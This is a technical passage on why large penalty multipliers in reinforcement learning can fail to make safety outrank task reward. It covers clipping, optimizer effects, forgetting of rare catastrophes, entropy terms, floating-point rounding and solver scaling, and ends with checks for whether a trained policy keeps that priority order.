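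*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the danger of a small gap with an agent that can eat cake or abstain. Cake gives a reward of 1 but leads to a bad state half the time. The risk of the bad state lowers the expected return by 1 + ε, so eating cake once is worse than abstaining by only ε. An error of that size can make the agent eat cake at every opportunity, which is the worst policy available. The paper proposes a learning rule that lowers the values of inferior actions without changing the best action's value. In the cake example, the rule nearly doubles the gap when γ is close to 1. Agents with such rules significantly outperformed the original DQN on Atari games, but doubling the gap is a small improvement compared with the accuracy that a multiplier of 1 million requires.

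*Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that an agent is more likely to confuse two actions when the gap between their values is small, but it also loses less by choosing the wrong one.

### A bound on the loss

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, calculated how much an agent can lose by acting on inaccurate values. If every learned Q-value is within ε of the true optimal one, and the agent always takes the action with the highest learned value, its expected return falls short of the optimum by at most

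2ε / (1 − γ)

*Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a short proof adapted from theirs. The action that looks best can be worse than the true best action by at most 2ε, because the agent may overrate the first by up to ε and underrate the second by up to ε. The agent can make such a mistake again at every later step. If L is the largest loss from any state, then L ≤ 2ε + γL, which gives the bound L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99.

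This loss is in units of the weighted sum, so it can consist of lost task reward, added collisions or both. Suppose the error is a fixed share κ of the multiplier, so that ε = κ · w. An unsafe policy can gain at most 100 units of task reward in the warehouse, so the bound implies

added safety cost ≤ 100/w + 2κ/(1 − γ)

Raising w shrinks only the first term. With κ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the second term is 0.02, so the bound allows two extra discounted collisions per 100 episodes however large w is. The bound gives no useful guarantee for the task, because at w = 1,000,000 it permits a loss of 20,000 units, and the robot can lose at most 100. These are worst cases, and a trained agent may do much better.

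Measuring ε directly requires knowing the true values. Singh and Yee note a measurable substitute, δ, which is the largest change that one more exact update would make to any state's value. The error in the state values is at most δ/(1 − γ). To guarantee an error below 0.05 at γ = 0.99, δ must be below 0.0005.

They also warn that a small loss in discounted reward can mean complete failure at the task. In their example, an agent's discount factor is so low that reaching the goal is worth hardly more than never reaching it. A large multiplier creates a similar problem. A parked robot that forgoes all 100 units of task value falls short of the best policy by only 0.01% of the range.

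### Uneven gaps

One experiment complicates the argument about resolution. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) studied a chain of 50 states in which the agent had to learn to move left. Low discount factors made the action gaps tiny, and learning failed below some threshold. Multiplying all rewards by 100 made no significant difference, though it should have helped if the absolute size of the gaps were the cause. Adding 100 to every action's value also made no significant difference, though it should have hurt if the cause were the size of the gaps relative to the values.

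The researchers concluded that the problem was how much the gaps varied between states, which they measured as the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the gap. If half the warehouse states have a gap of 0.1 between safe actions, and a wrong move in the other half causes a certain collision, this measure is about 1.5 at w = 100 and 3.5 at w = 1,000,000. On this account, a large multiplier is harmful because it enlarges the gaps in dangerous states and leaves the rest unchanged.

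The learner in this experiment was linear and the rewards were sparse, so the result may not carry over to a neural network with large penalties. But the effect of sharing parameters between states probably does. The learner succeeded at all discount factors when it stored a separate value for every state, and it failed only when neighboring states shared parameters. All states share parameters in a neural network, so fitting a huge value in one place can disturb small differences elsewhere.

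van Seijen and colleagues evened out the gaps by learning values on a logarithmic scale. To limit the bias that logarithms introduce when outcomes are random, their method first averages over chance on the ordinary scale.

### Losses that ignore outliers

Value networks often learn by minimizing the squared difference between prediction and target. The best prediction under this loss is the mean, which is what the weighted sum requires. Patterson, Liao and White (2022) note in *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* that squared errors are sensitive to outliers, which skew the solution and cause large, erratic updates. Practitioners usually respond by clipping the gradients, rewards or errors. But a rare collision is also an outlier, so clipping weakens the designer's penalty for it.

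The Huber loss is a common compromise between squared and absolute error. For an error e and a threshold of 1, it equals e²/2 if e is between −1 and 1, and |e| − 1/2 otherwise. Beyond the threshold, the gradient no longer grows with the error. Clipping the error to between −1 and 1, as DQN does, produces the same updates.

Suppose an action leads to a collision, with a reward of −1,000, with probability 0.01 and to a reward of 0 otherwise, so its true mean is −10. If the prediction q is slightly below zero, the safe outcomes pull it up with force 0.99 · |q| and the collisions pull it down with force 0.01 · 1. These forces balance at q = −0.01/0.99, or about −0.01. The size of the penalty does not enter the calculation, so a penalty of 1 million gives the same answer.

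| Chance of a collision | True mean, w = 1,000 | Huber prediction, w = 1,000 | Huber prediction, w = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| 1% | −10 | −0.010 | −0.010 |
| 10% | −100 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| 40% | −400 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| 60% | −600 | −999.3 | −999,999.3 |

The network in this example has learned perfectly, since −0.01 is the exact minimum of its loss. Its estimate reflects the full penalty only when a collision is more likely than not. If each warehouse route always earns its listed task value unless the robot collides, the robot drives through the loading bay, as it did under reward clipping.

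Patterson and colleagues object that clipping errors in the usual way does not minimize any known loss. They derive sound algorithms for the Huber and absolute losses, but these still give outliers less weight. A designer who needs the mean can raise the Huber threshold above the largest possible error, but this allows the large updates that the Huber loss was meant to prevent.

### What gradient clipping and Adam do to one huge error

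With a squared loss, the software may still limit the penalty's effect when it updates the network. Training adjusts the network after each batch of examples, using the gradient of the loss. Gradient-norm clipping shortens any gradient that exceeds a maximum length to that maximum.

In the simplest case, a network learns a single number, the value of an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision. Each batch has 256 examples, and the gradient norm is clipped to 1. About 97.5% of batches contain no collision. In the others, the penalty produces a gradient of about w/256 that lowers the prediction, and clipping reduces this gradient to 1. The prediction settles at −0.0253/0.9747, or about −0.026, whether w is 1,000 or 1,000,000, although the true values are −0.1 and −100. Clipping the gradient norm in this example amounts to a Huber loss on batch averages, so it limits the influence of rare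 batches rather than rare examples.

In a full network, clipping also shrinks the useful part of the gradient. If one example in a batch of 256 has an error of 1 million, it accounts for nearly all of the clipped gradient, and the other examples have almost no effect on that update.

Adam, the optimizer that trains many of these networks, limits the penalty in a different way. For each parameter, it keeps a running average of the gradient and a running average of the squared gradient. It then moves the parameter by

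learning rate × average gradient / √(average squared gradient)

With Adam's standard settings, the running average of gradients gives a new gradient a weight of 0.1, and the running average of squared gradients gives its square a weight of 0.001. If one batch produces a gradient g that is far larger than usual, the next step is 0.1 · g/√(0.001 · g²), or about 3.2 times the learning rate, whatever the size of g. Including that step, the spike moves the parameter by a total of about 32 times the learning rate, and a larger penalty does not increase this distance.

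A larger w does prolong the slowdown in learning after a collision. The second average decays slowly, and until the spike has faded from it, ordinary gradients barely move the parameter. If the spike was 10,000 times the usual gradient, its share of the average takes about 11,500 updates to fall to the level of ordinary gradients. If w is 1,000 times as large, this takes about 25,000 updates. Raising w in this range therefore makes the robot slower to learn deliveries without giving the collision any more influence. This may be one reason several of the experiments above found slower training under large penalties.

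### Forgetting the danger

The examples so far assume that collisions keep appearing in the training data. A robot that learns to avoid them stops producing them.

Algorithms such as DQN store recent steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Suppose the buffer holds the last million steps, each trip takes 100 steps, and the robot collides on one trip in 10,000. The buffer then contains one collision on average, and none about 37% of the time. When it contains one, a random batch of 256 steps includes it about once every 3,900 updates. If the robot becomes ten times as safe, the buffer is free of collisions 90% of the time. During those periods, the size of the multiplier makes no difference because none of the stored rewards includes a collision penalty.

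Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) described the resulting cycle in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. After the agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, its replay buffer fills with safe experience and the network's values for the dangerous states drift, until eventually the agent tries the dangerous action again. The paper argues that large negative rewards cannot prevent this, because they stop discouraging the agent once the catastrophic episodes have left the buffer. An agent that stores each state's value separately avoids this problem because learning about safe states does not change its values for dangerous ones.

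To demonstrate the cycle, Lipton and colleagues built a game called Adventure Seeker. A player stands on a hill, at a position between 0 and 1, and each turn moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus some random noise. The reward equals the position, so it increases with height, but the player falls off at the edge and the episode ends. A good policy moves left above some height and right below it. A DQN agent with one hidden layer of 128 units quickly found such a policy, but as training continued, it collapsed into always moving right and fell off. On Cart-Pole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, DQN's failures settled at a constant rate instead of stopping.

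Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm stores the preceding states in a separate danger buffer, which it never empties. The second network trains on equal numbers of danger and safe states. The agent subtracts λ times the predicted probability from its learning target, with λ rising gradually to its full value.

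On Adventure Seeker, with λ = 40 and a warning period of 5 steps, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, some agents with a 5-step warning survived for millions of steps, but others failed often because 5 steps before a fall is too late to correct course. A 20-step warning worked much better. Agents needed the danger signal while a safe action still existed. Similarly, in the shelf example, penalizing an earlier state lowered the needed penalty.

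Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophes more often from the ordinary replay buffer, but this did not improve on DQN. Oversampling changes the exchange rate between objectives. If the software makes each collision 100 times as likely to be sampled as each other transition, and does not correct for it, an action with a 1% chance of −1,000 gets a value of about −500 instead of −10.

The results on three Atari games were less uniform. Agents with intrinsic fear earned more reward than DQN on all three, and on Asteroids they also lost fewer lives. On Seaquest, they lost lives about as often as DQN did. Lipton and colleagues suspect that these agents had reached a region where trading lives for points was worthwhile. A weighted sum permits this trade because λ is itself a multiplier, and it was only 0.5 for the Atari games. Intrinsic fear helps an agent remember a danger, but the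 designer still has to choose how heavily to penalize it.

These experiments are a decade old and used small networks. Later studies have found forgetting in newer algorithms, mostly when the task changes. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents learned four parking tasks in sequence, for 500,000 steps each. Soft actor-critic (SAC), which uses a replay buffer, kept its earlier skills while enough old examples remained in the buffer and lost them as new data replaced those examples. PPO, which trains only on fresh data, showed signs of forgetting after each switch. The SAC result fits Lipton and colleagues' explanation, although here the old examples disappeared because the task changed rather than because the agent had become safe.

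Training with an explicit safety constraint does not prevent forgetting either. *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) trained simulated robots on a series of altered versions of the same task. CPO, a constrained algorithm, forgot in every case, losing 46.6% on one robot's original task and 15.1% on another's. A method that discourages changes to the network weights most important for earlier tasks reduced the forgetting. It also had the lowest average total safety cost when combined with a safety penalty.

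Language models can lose safety training in a similar way. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) trained two models with a safety reward on 1,000 harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward on 1,000 harmless ones. It then fine-tuned them on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and tracked the safety reward as the models moved away from their starting point. A training method designed for robustness preserved more of the safety reward at its best setting. A multiplier used in the first stage has no direct effect in the second, because the objective no longer includes the safety reward.

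Another approach supplies examples of danger from outside, so the agent need not experience it first. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues, 2025), an external memory stores a few examples of dangerous behavior, and the agent receives a negative reward when its recent observations resemble them. In a simulated street where death ends the episode without any penalty, the agent learned to avoid dying. Changing the threshold for the fear response produced a range of behaviors that the paper compares to anxiety disorders. As with λ, someone has to choose how cautious the agent should be.

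### Agents that keep every action possible

Some algorithms choose actions at random on purpose, even after training. SAC maximizes the return plus a temperature α times the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. The optimal policy takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes the value of future randomness, so no action has a probability of exactly zero.

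Suppose a robot chooses between two actions that are alike except that one causes an immediate collision. It chooses the unsafe action with probability 1/(1 + e^(w/α)), which depends only on the ratio of w to α. The robot collides 27% of the time at a ratio of 1, 0.7% at a ratio of 5, and 0.0045% at a ratio of 10.

In the warehouse, w = 5,000 is above the needed multiplier, and the three routes score 40, 10 and −80. If the robot makes a single choice among them at a temperature of 10, it takes the long way round 95% of the time and the main aisle about 5%. At w = 50,000, it almost never takes the main aisle at that temperature, but raising the temperature to 100 brings the probability back up to 0.8%.

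The previous section showed that multiplying the whole weighted sum by a constant is harmless in theory. When the objective includes an entropy term, as in SAC, this holds only if the temperature α is multiplied by the same constant (*POISE*, 2026). If a designer divides all rewards by 1,000 but leaves α at 1, a penalty of 1,000 becomes 1, and the robot in the two-action example collides 27% of the time.

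*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) extends the penalty theorem from *Safe Value Functions* to agents whose objective includes an entropy term. Without that term, every penalty above a finite threshold gives exactly the same optimal policies as a ban on unsafe actions. No finite penalty does this when the term is included, but a large enough one can bring the policy as close as the designer likes to the best policy under the ban.

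Their proof shows how the penalty p must grow. It considers states from which the robot can still avoid failure. Safe actions there have a value of at least v₁, and unsafe ones have a value of at most u₁ + α · u₂ − p · u₃. The constants depend on the environment, and u₃ is the smallest discounted safety cost that an unsafe action can lead to. The probability of an unsafe action is therefore at most

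exp[(u₁ − v₁)/α + u₂ − u₃ · p/α]

To keep this below a tolerance δ, it is enough that

p > (u₁ − v₁)/u₃ + α · (u₂ − ln δ)/u₃

For a fixed environment, this penalty grows in proportion to the temperature α but only with the logarithm of 1/δ. Making the tolerance δ 1,000 times as strict adds about 6.9 · α/u₃. Delay raises the penalty faster, because u₃ shrinks by the factor γ with each further step between the unsafe action and the failure.

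A designer can also deploy the trained policy's mode, which always takes the most probable action. The mode is exactly safe once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, even though the randomizing policy is not.

Massiani and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a small grid world with a cliff, where they could compute the policies numerically. Policies became safer as the penalty rose and less safe as the temperature rose, and no fixed penalty kept the policy safe once the temperature was high enough.

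Training at a higher temperature also helped agents withstand disturbances. The researchers trained SAC to hold a pendulum near an angle from which it could not recover, with a penalty of 90 for falling. They then tested the mode of each policy with random disturbances added to its actions. At one level of disturbance, agents trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of episodes, while those trained at 0.5 avoided it in all of them. The entropy term rewards having many usable actions, so training at a higher temperature kept the pendulum farther from the angle where recovery was impossible.

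Higher temperatures also had a drawback with a one-legged hopping robot. Some agents learned a slower gait, and others learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright. The temperature can contribute to both failures described at the start, because it makes a randomizing policy less safe and can make its mode too cautious to do the task.

Some versions of SAC adjust α automatically to keep the entropy near a target. If every state offered one safe and one unsafe action, an entropy target of 0.5 would force the robot to take the unsafe action about 20% of the time, whatever w is. In practice, the target applies to the average over states, so the robot can behave more randomly where that is safe.

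### How much better value networks help

Newer value networks reduce several of these problems. They build on the categorical value learning of the previous section, in which the network assigns probabilities to a fixed list of possible returns, called bins. *Start Classifying* (2026), which applies the idea to language models, describes how training converts each target into probabilities over the bins, often spread over several neighbors by a bell curve, and minimizes the cross-entropy loss used for classification.

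The gradient at the network's output for each bin is the predicted probability minus the target probability. It lies between −1 and 1 whether the bin stands for −10 or −1,000,000, so a collision no longer causes a huge update. Unlike the Huber loss, cross-entropy still preserves the size of the penalty. For the action with a 1% chance of −1,000, the best prediction gives the −1,000 bin a probability of 0.01, which results in a value of −10.

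Several recent papers report that classification losses work well. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adopted one because a squared loss was susceptible to outliers. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) removed parts of its algorithm one at a time and found the classification loss crucial. These results concern stability and performance on general control tasks, not the choice between two safe actions when the penalty for a collision is 1 million.

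The bins limit the resolution. If 128 evenly spaced bins cover the range from −1,000,000 to 100, neighbors are about 7,900 units apart. Rounding each target to the nearest bin would put every task value from 0 to 100 into the same one. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes purely bin-based methods for this loss of detail, argues that naive use of the classification loss gives biased values, and proposes a modified loss that uses the exact target. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) fits returns into a fixed range by dividing them by the largest return seen so far. If a penalty of 1 million set that scale, all task values would again fall into a tiny part of the range.

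Exponentially spaced bins solve much of this problem because they are narrow near zero and wide far from it. *Simulus* (2025) combines 128 such bins with bell-curve targets to handle rewards that differ greatly in size and frequency. Such a network can represent both a difference of 0.1 between task values and a penalty of 1 million.

But the network must also estimate the probability of a collision very accurately. With a bin at −1,000,000, an error of 0.00000005 in that bin's probability, the same 5 parts in 100 million as before, changes the value by 0.05. If the network assigns a one-in-a-million chance of collision to a perfectly safe action, that action's value is off by 1, ten times the difference between the two safe actions. The gradient correcting this error is only one-millionth, so training reduces it very slowly.

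When some risk is unavoidable, a larger penalty multiplier w increases the data needed to compare actions, even with a perfect network. Suppose two actions both have a collision chance of 1 in 10,000 and differ by 0.1 in task value. At w = 1,000,000, the return of each has a standard deviation of about 10,000. An agent that averages sampled returns needs 40 billion episodes to reduce the standard error of one estimate to 0.05. At w = 5,000, it needs 1 million episodes, because the number grows with the square of w.

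## Limits of floating-point numbers

A learner that stores each action's value in its own table entry avoids the errors of a neural network, which are usually far larger than rounding errors. But the stored values still have a limited number of digits, so if a penalty of 1 million and a task reward of 0.01 are added together, rounding can erase the reward.

### How computers round large numbers

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, which resembles scientific notation. In 6.02 × 10^23, the significand is 6.02 and the exponent is 23. The exponent sets the number's size, and the length of the significand limits the number's precision. With a four-digit significand, 1 million is 1.000 × 10^6 and the next larger number is 1.001 × 10^6, or 1,001,000. Adding 3 to 1 million therefore gives a result that rounds back to 1 million.

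Computers use binary digits, so the spacing between neighboring floating-point numbers doubles at every power of two. The table compares four common formats. Google developed bfloat16 for machine learning. It has about the same range as float32 but far fewer digits.

| | float64 | float32 | float16 | bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits in the significand | 53 | 24 | 11 | 8 |
| Spacing near 1,000 | 10^−13 | 0.00006 | 0.5 | 4 |
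| Spacing near 1 million | 10^−10 | 0.0625 | out of range | 4,096 |
| Spacing near 10 million | 2 × 10^−9 | 1 | out of range | 65,536 |
| Spacing near 100 million | 1.5 × 10^−8 | 8 | out of range | 524,288 |
| Largest finite value | 1.8 × 10^308 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 65,504 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| Largest w that preserves a task difference of 0.01 | 7 × 10^13 | 131,072 | 16 | 2 |

The last row gives the size up to which neighboring floating-point numbers are less than 0.01 apart. If w is larger than this, two outcomes that each include one penalty of w and differ by 0.01 in task reward can round to the same number.

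The limit applies only when a number combines a penalty with a task reward. Two safe trips worth 40 and 60 stay distinct in every format, whatever w is. But strict priority also requires the agent to choose by task reward between equally dangerous options. If a collision is certain, for example, the robot may still be able to earn either 60 or 70 units first. At w = 5,000, which was large enough for the three warehouse routes, the totals are −4,940 and −4,930. Bfloat16 rounds both to −4,928, so the robot has no reason to prefer the option worth 70.

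Dividing every reward by w doesn't help, because the spacing between floating-point numbers shrinks along with their size. At w = 1 million, the penalty becomes −1 and a task difference of 0.01 becomes 0.00000001. Float32 numbers just below 1 are about 0.00000006 apart, so the difference is still lost to rounding.

### Where training loses the task reward

Suppose the software uses float32 and w is 1 million. The software first loses precision when it adds the two rewards. If the robot earns 0.01 on the step when it collides, the sum rounds to −1,000,000. This rounding affects only that step and rarely matters.

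Software often computes returns backward from the end of an episode, multiplying the later return by γ and adding the current reward. This spreads the loss to earlier steps. With γ = 0.99, the penalty's share of the return stays above 262,144 for the last 133 steps before the collision. At that size, adjacent floating-point numbers are at least 0.031 apart, so adding 0.01 changes nothing. A robot that earned 0.01 on each of those steps gets the same computed return as one that earned nothing, although its discounted task reward is about 0.74 higher.

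A table-based learner can lose much more in the Bellman update, which moves a stored value part of the way toward a new target:

new value = old value + learning rate × (target − old value)

Near −1 million, a correction smaller than 0.031, half the spacing between adjacent floating-point numbers, leaves the stored value unchanged. The value therefore stops moving about 3 units from a fixed target at a learning rate of 0.01, and about 31 units away at a rate of 0.001. One stored value can be too high and another too low, so the learner may rank two equally dangerous actions wrongly even if their task rewards differ by several units.

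Policy-gradient methods compute an advantage by subtracting a baseline from the return. If the return is −999,999.40 and the baseline is −999,999.41, the advantage should be 0.01. In float32, the two numbers round to −999,999.375 and −999,999.4375, which gives an advantage of 0.0625. The subtraction is exact, but it removes the digits that were correct and leaves mostly the earlier rounding errors, an effect called cancellation.

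Squaring a large error roughly doubles its number of digits. An error of 1 million has a square of 10^12, and 32-bit floating-point numbers near that size are 65,536 apart. If the other 255 examples in a batch have squared errors of 100 each, their total of 25,500 is lost to rounding and has no effect on the reported loss. These examples still affect training, because the gradient depends on the errors themselves, but the loss curve no longer shows whether the agent is learning the task.

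In a batch average, the result can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a batch contains one reward of −1 million and 4,095 rewards of 0.03. If the software starts with the penalty and adds the others one at a time, each small reward is lost to rounding and the total stays at −1 million. If it adds the small rewards first, their total of about 123 is large enough to change the result. The same thing happens in double precision (float64) with more extreme numbers. *Real Numbers are not Real*, a guide from the optimization software company Gurobi, gives an example in which adding 10^−16 to 1 twice produces a different result from adding the two small numbers first. Many libraries reduce the problem by adding numbers in blocks.

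### Overflow in 16-bit training

These rounding errors mainly damage the task reward. Float16 can also lose the ranking of outcomes by safety, because it rounds numbers with a magnitude of 65,520 or more to infinity. At w = 100,000, one collision and two collisions both score minus infinity. Subtracting one of these scores from the other gives NaN ("not a number"), and a single NaN in a batch makes the batch average NaN.

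A smaller penalty can still make gradients overflow because of loss scaling, a standard technique in float16 training. Small gradients would otherwise round to zero in float16, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor and divides the gradients by it afterward. The machine-learning library PyTorch starts with a factor of 65,536 by default. If any gradient overflows, PyTorch skips the update and halves the factor. After 2,000 consecutive updates without an overflow, it doubles the factor.

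Suppose a collision produces an error of 1,000 in a batch of 256. With a mean squared error, its gradient at the network's output is 2 × 1,000/256, or about 7.8. Multiplying it by the factor of 65,536 gives about 512,000, which overflows. The gradient fits only once the factor has fallen to 8,192. In the replay-buffer example from the previous section, a collision appeared in a batch about once every 3,900 updates. If collisions came at exactly that interval, the factor would double between one collision and the next, and PyTorch would skip every update that contained a collision. The agent would never learn from the penalty, although training would otherwise look normal.

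### Three ranked objectives

A third objective quickly uses up float32's precision because the ratios between weights multiply. Suppose the warehouse ranks collisions above damaged parcels and damaged parcels above deliveries, with weights of 100 million, 10,000 and 1. After one collision, the total is near −100 million, where adjacent float32 values are 8 apart. The total still shows how many parcels the robot damaged, but it reflects deliveries only in steps of 8 units. In bfloat16, even ten damaged parcels, worth 100,000 units, do not change the total.

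Float64 holds about 16 decimal digits, which is enough for four objectives when each weight is 10,000 times the next. With five, the largest weight is 10^16, where adjacent float64 values are 2 apart, so a change of 1 in the lowest-priority objective can be lost. The airline ranking of 100 pilots needed a weight of 10^99. Float64 can store a number that large, but only to about 16 digits, so most pilots' preferences would not affect the total.

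### What float64 repairs

For two objectives, float64 removes nearly all the rounding problems of a table-based learner. Near 1 million, adjacent float64 values are about a ten-billionth apart, so the return, the Bellman update and the advantage all preserve a difference of 0.01. Float64 does not address clipping, the rarity of collisions or a network's approximation error.

The whole calculation also has to use the wider format. Python's standard floating-point numbers are float64, so a reward function written in Python may add the penalty and the task reward accurately, but the learning code may then convert the sum to float32. Converting it back later does not restore the lost digits.

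Reinforcement learning of language models often mixes number formats. The network computes in bfloat16 for speed, while the training code keeps rewards and advantages in float32, which takes little extra memory because there are few of them. The formats vary with the library and its settings, so a designer has to check each stage. The network's value head, which predicts returns, may also run in bfloat16, and its predictions near −1,000 can then change only in steps of 4.

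Storing advantages in bfloat16 would also worsen the problem with group normalization. In the earlier group of eight responses with one violation, raising w to 100,000 gives safe right answers an advantage of 0.37798 and safe wrong answers 0.37795. Bfloat16 rounds both to 0.3789, which removes the remaining task signal.

### What solver makers advise

Optimization software has had the same problem for decades, usually in float64. A solver such as Gurobi finds the best solution to a problem with explicit constraints, and its users often rank objectives by giving one a large weight M. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* calls this a common trick and recommends making M as small as possible or using Gurobi's separate feature for ranked objectives. Gurobi's *Multiple Objectives* advises against weights above 10^6 or below 10^−6. A very large weight can cause numerical difficulties, and an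 objective with a very small weight may fall below the solver's tolerances, so the solver effectively ignores it.

A tolerance is the error that a solver accepts when it checks a solution, because rounded numbers may not satisfy an equation exactly. Gurobi's default is 10^−6 for most checks, whatever the size of the numbers. Its limits on weights therefore do not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, but they show that float64 alone does not make a large multiplier safe.

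The advice is a precaution, and large weights do not always fail. A reply in the Gurobi support forum thread *Most efficient way to solve multiple objectives* confirms the limit of 10^6 but adds that Gurobi can often handle very large objective values if the rest of the problem is well scaled.

Gurobi demonstrates the effect of bad scaling with a linear program of 975 constraints and 2,172 variables. A script rescaled the variables by random factors, which changes their units but not the mathematical problem.

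| Largest rescaling factor | Solver iterations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,022 | Correct optimum |
| 10^3 | 1,476 | Correct optimum |
| 10^7 | 16,200 | Same optimal value, but a warning that the solution badly violates the constraints |
| 10^8 | 488 | Wrongly reported as "infeasible or unbounded" |

The test rescaled variables instead of adding a large weight to one objective, so it shows only how sensitive a solver can be to the size of its numbers. *Numerical considerations*, a guide to another solver, HiGHS, explains that HiGHS rescales the constraints internally, but that this helps a badly scaled model only to a limited extent.

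### Ill-conditioning and big-M constants

A large penalty can also make a problem ill-conditioned, as Massiani and colleagues warned. Suppose the robot learns its distance x from the middle of a corridor and its speed y by minimizing

w · x² + (y − 1)²

The best choice is x = 0 and y = 1 for every positive w. Gradient descent, which repeatedly moves both numbers downhill, needs a step size below 1/w, because otherwise x overshoots 0 by more each time. With a step size of 1/(2w), x reaches 0 at once, but each step closes only a fraction 1/w of the remaining gap in y. At w = 1 million, reducing that gap to a tenth takes about 2.3 million steps. In float32 at this w, a robot that starts from a standstill stops gaining speed at about y = 0.97, because the steps become too small to change y.

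The condition number measures how much a problem can magnify small relative errors in its input. Gurobi gives the example of a two-by-two matrix with ones on the diagonal and M in one corner, whose condition number is at least M². With M = 1 million, errors can grow by a factor of 10^12. In the worst case, this leaves about 4 of float64's 16 digits correct, and raising M to 100 million can leave no correct digits.

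Large constants cause a similar problem in constraints. Suppose a company can produce an amount x at a factory only if it pays a fixed cost to open it. Modelers often write this as

x ≤ M · y

where y is 1 if the factory is open and 0 if it is closed. With M = 1 million, the constraint seems to allow no production at a closed factory. But Gurobi accepts y as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of one. A value of y = 0.0000099999 counts as closed and still allows the factory to produce 9.999 units almost free of the fixed cost. If the modeler knows that production never exceeds 1,000, setting M to 1,000 reduces the loophole to 0.01 units. Gurobi can also enforce the rule directly, without M, though often more slowly.

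Splitting the large constant into smaller ones doesn't help. In Gurobi's example, a chain of six factors of 10 replaces a factor of 1 million. Each coefficient is small, but an error of one-millionth at one end of the chain can still become an error of 1 at the other.

### Giving each priority its own digits

Cococcioni, Pappalardo and Sergeyev, in *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology*, avoid large weights by changing the arithmetic. They use an infinite unit called grossone, written here as G. The top objective has weight 1, the second 1/G and the third 1/G². Since G is infinite, 1/G is smaller than any ordinary positive number but still above zero.

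For one collision, three damaged parcels and 60 units of deliveries, the total is

−1 − 3/G + 60/G²

The computer stores −1, −3 and 60 as separate floating-point numbers. It adds each part separately and compares two totals by the first part that differs. The 60 units of deliveries therefore aren't lost to rounding, however large the penalty for a collision. This is an arithmetic version of Hausner's ordered list of utilities.

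The paper proves that the single objective has exactly the same optimal solutions as the ranked problem if the objectives and constraints are linear and the set of permitted solutions is bounded and nonempty. If a corner of that set is not optimal in the ranked problem, there is a highest-ranked objective on which it falls short. That shortfall outweighs any advantage on lower-ranked objectives, because no finite sum of terms with higher powers of 1/G can equal it.

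The designer no longer has to find M, and the solver solves only one linear program instead of up to one per objective. But standard solvers can't process such numbers, so Cococcioni and his coauthors adapted the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear programs, to work with them.

Keeping safety and deliveries as separate parts also makes exact ties important, because deliveries count only when two routes are equally safe. Suppose one route has two stretches with expected collisions of 0.1 and 0.2, and another has a single stretch with 0.3. The routes are equally safe, but in float64, 0.1 + 0.2 is slightly larger than 0.3, so a strict comparison prefers the second route however many deliveries the first one allows. To prevent this, the software has to treat very small differences in safety as ties, which means the designer must choose a tolerance even though there is no multiplier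 to set.

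## Testing whether a trained policy keeps the order

A low collision count does not prove that safety takes priority. The robot may rarely collide because w is large enough, because the test warehouse offers little reward for taking risks, or because the robot hardly moves. Five checks help tell these cases apart. The first takes minutes, and the others need new training runs or many test episodes.

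### Log the exchange rate at every step

To measure the effective exchange rate, the designer passes two pairs of steps through the training code. The steps in one pair differ only in whether a collision occurs, and those in the other differ only by one unit of task reward. At each stage from the reward function to the loss, the designer divides the difference within the first pair by the difference within the second. This ratio is the exchange rate, and it should equal w at every stage.

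If the rate drops at some stage, that stage is clipping, compressing or rounding the penalty. To test normalization over a group or batch, the designer should add a violation to one response in a real batch and compare the advantages with and without it. The designer should keep logging throughout training, because running statistics can weaken the penalty as the robot becomes safer.

Some algorithms also redefine the multiplier. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) rescale the gradient of the safety cost to the same length as the gradient of the task reward. A multiplier of 1 then gives both equal influence on each update. A multiplier of 10 gives safety 91% of the influence, but it no longer means that a violation offsets 10 units of task reward.

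### Train with several multipliers

Next, the designer trains agents with at least five values of w spread over several powers of ten, using several random seeds for each. If w becomes large enough, violations fall and then level off at the lowest rate the robot can achieve. If violations are still falling at the largest w, either the sweep has not reached the needed multiplier or none exists, as in the example where collision risk rose with the square of speed. *CSPO* (2026) similarly notes that in constrained problems, smooth penalty functions typically enforce the constraint exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity.

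Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10 on eight simulated tasks, with 10 seeds each. On all eight tasks, the average safety cost kept falling as the multiplier rose, with no threshold in that range. However, the range spans only a factor of 100, and the experiments use the rescaled gradients just described. In *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019), the highest coefficient tested generally reduced violations the most, often by a factor of ten or more. Where it did, the sweep ended too early to find a threshold.

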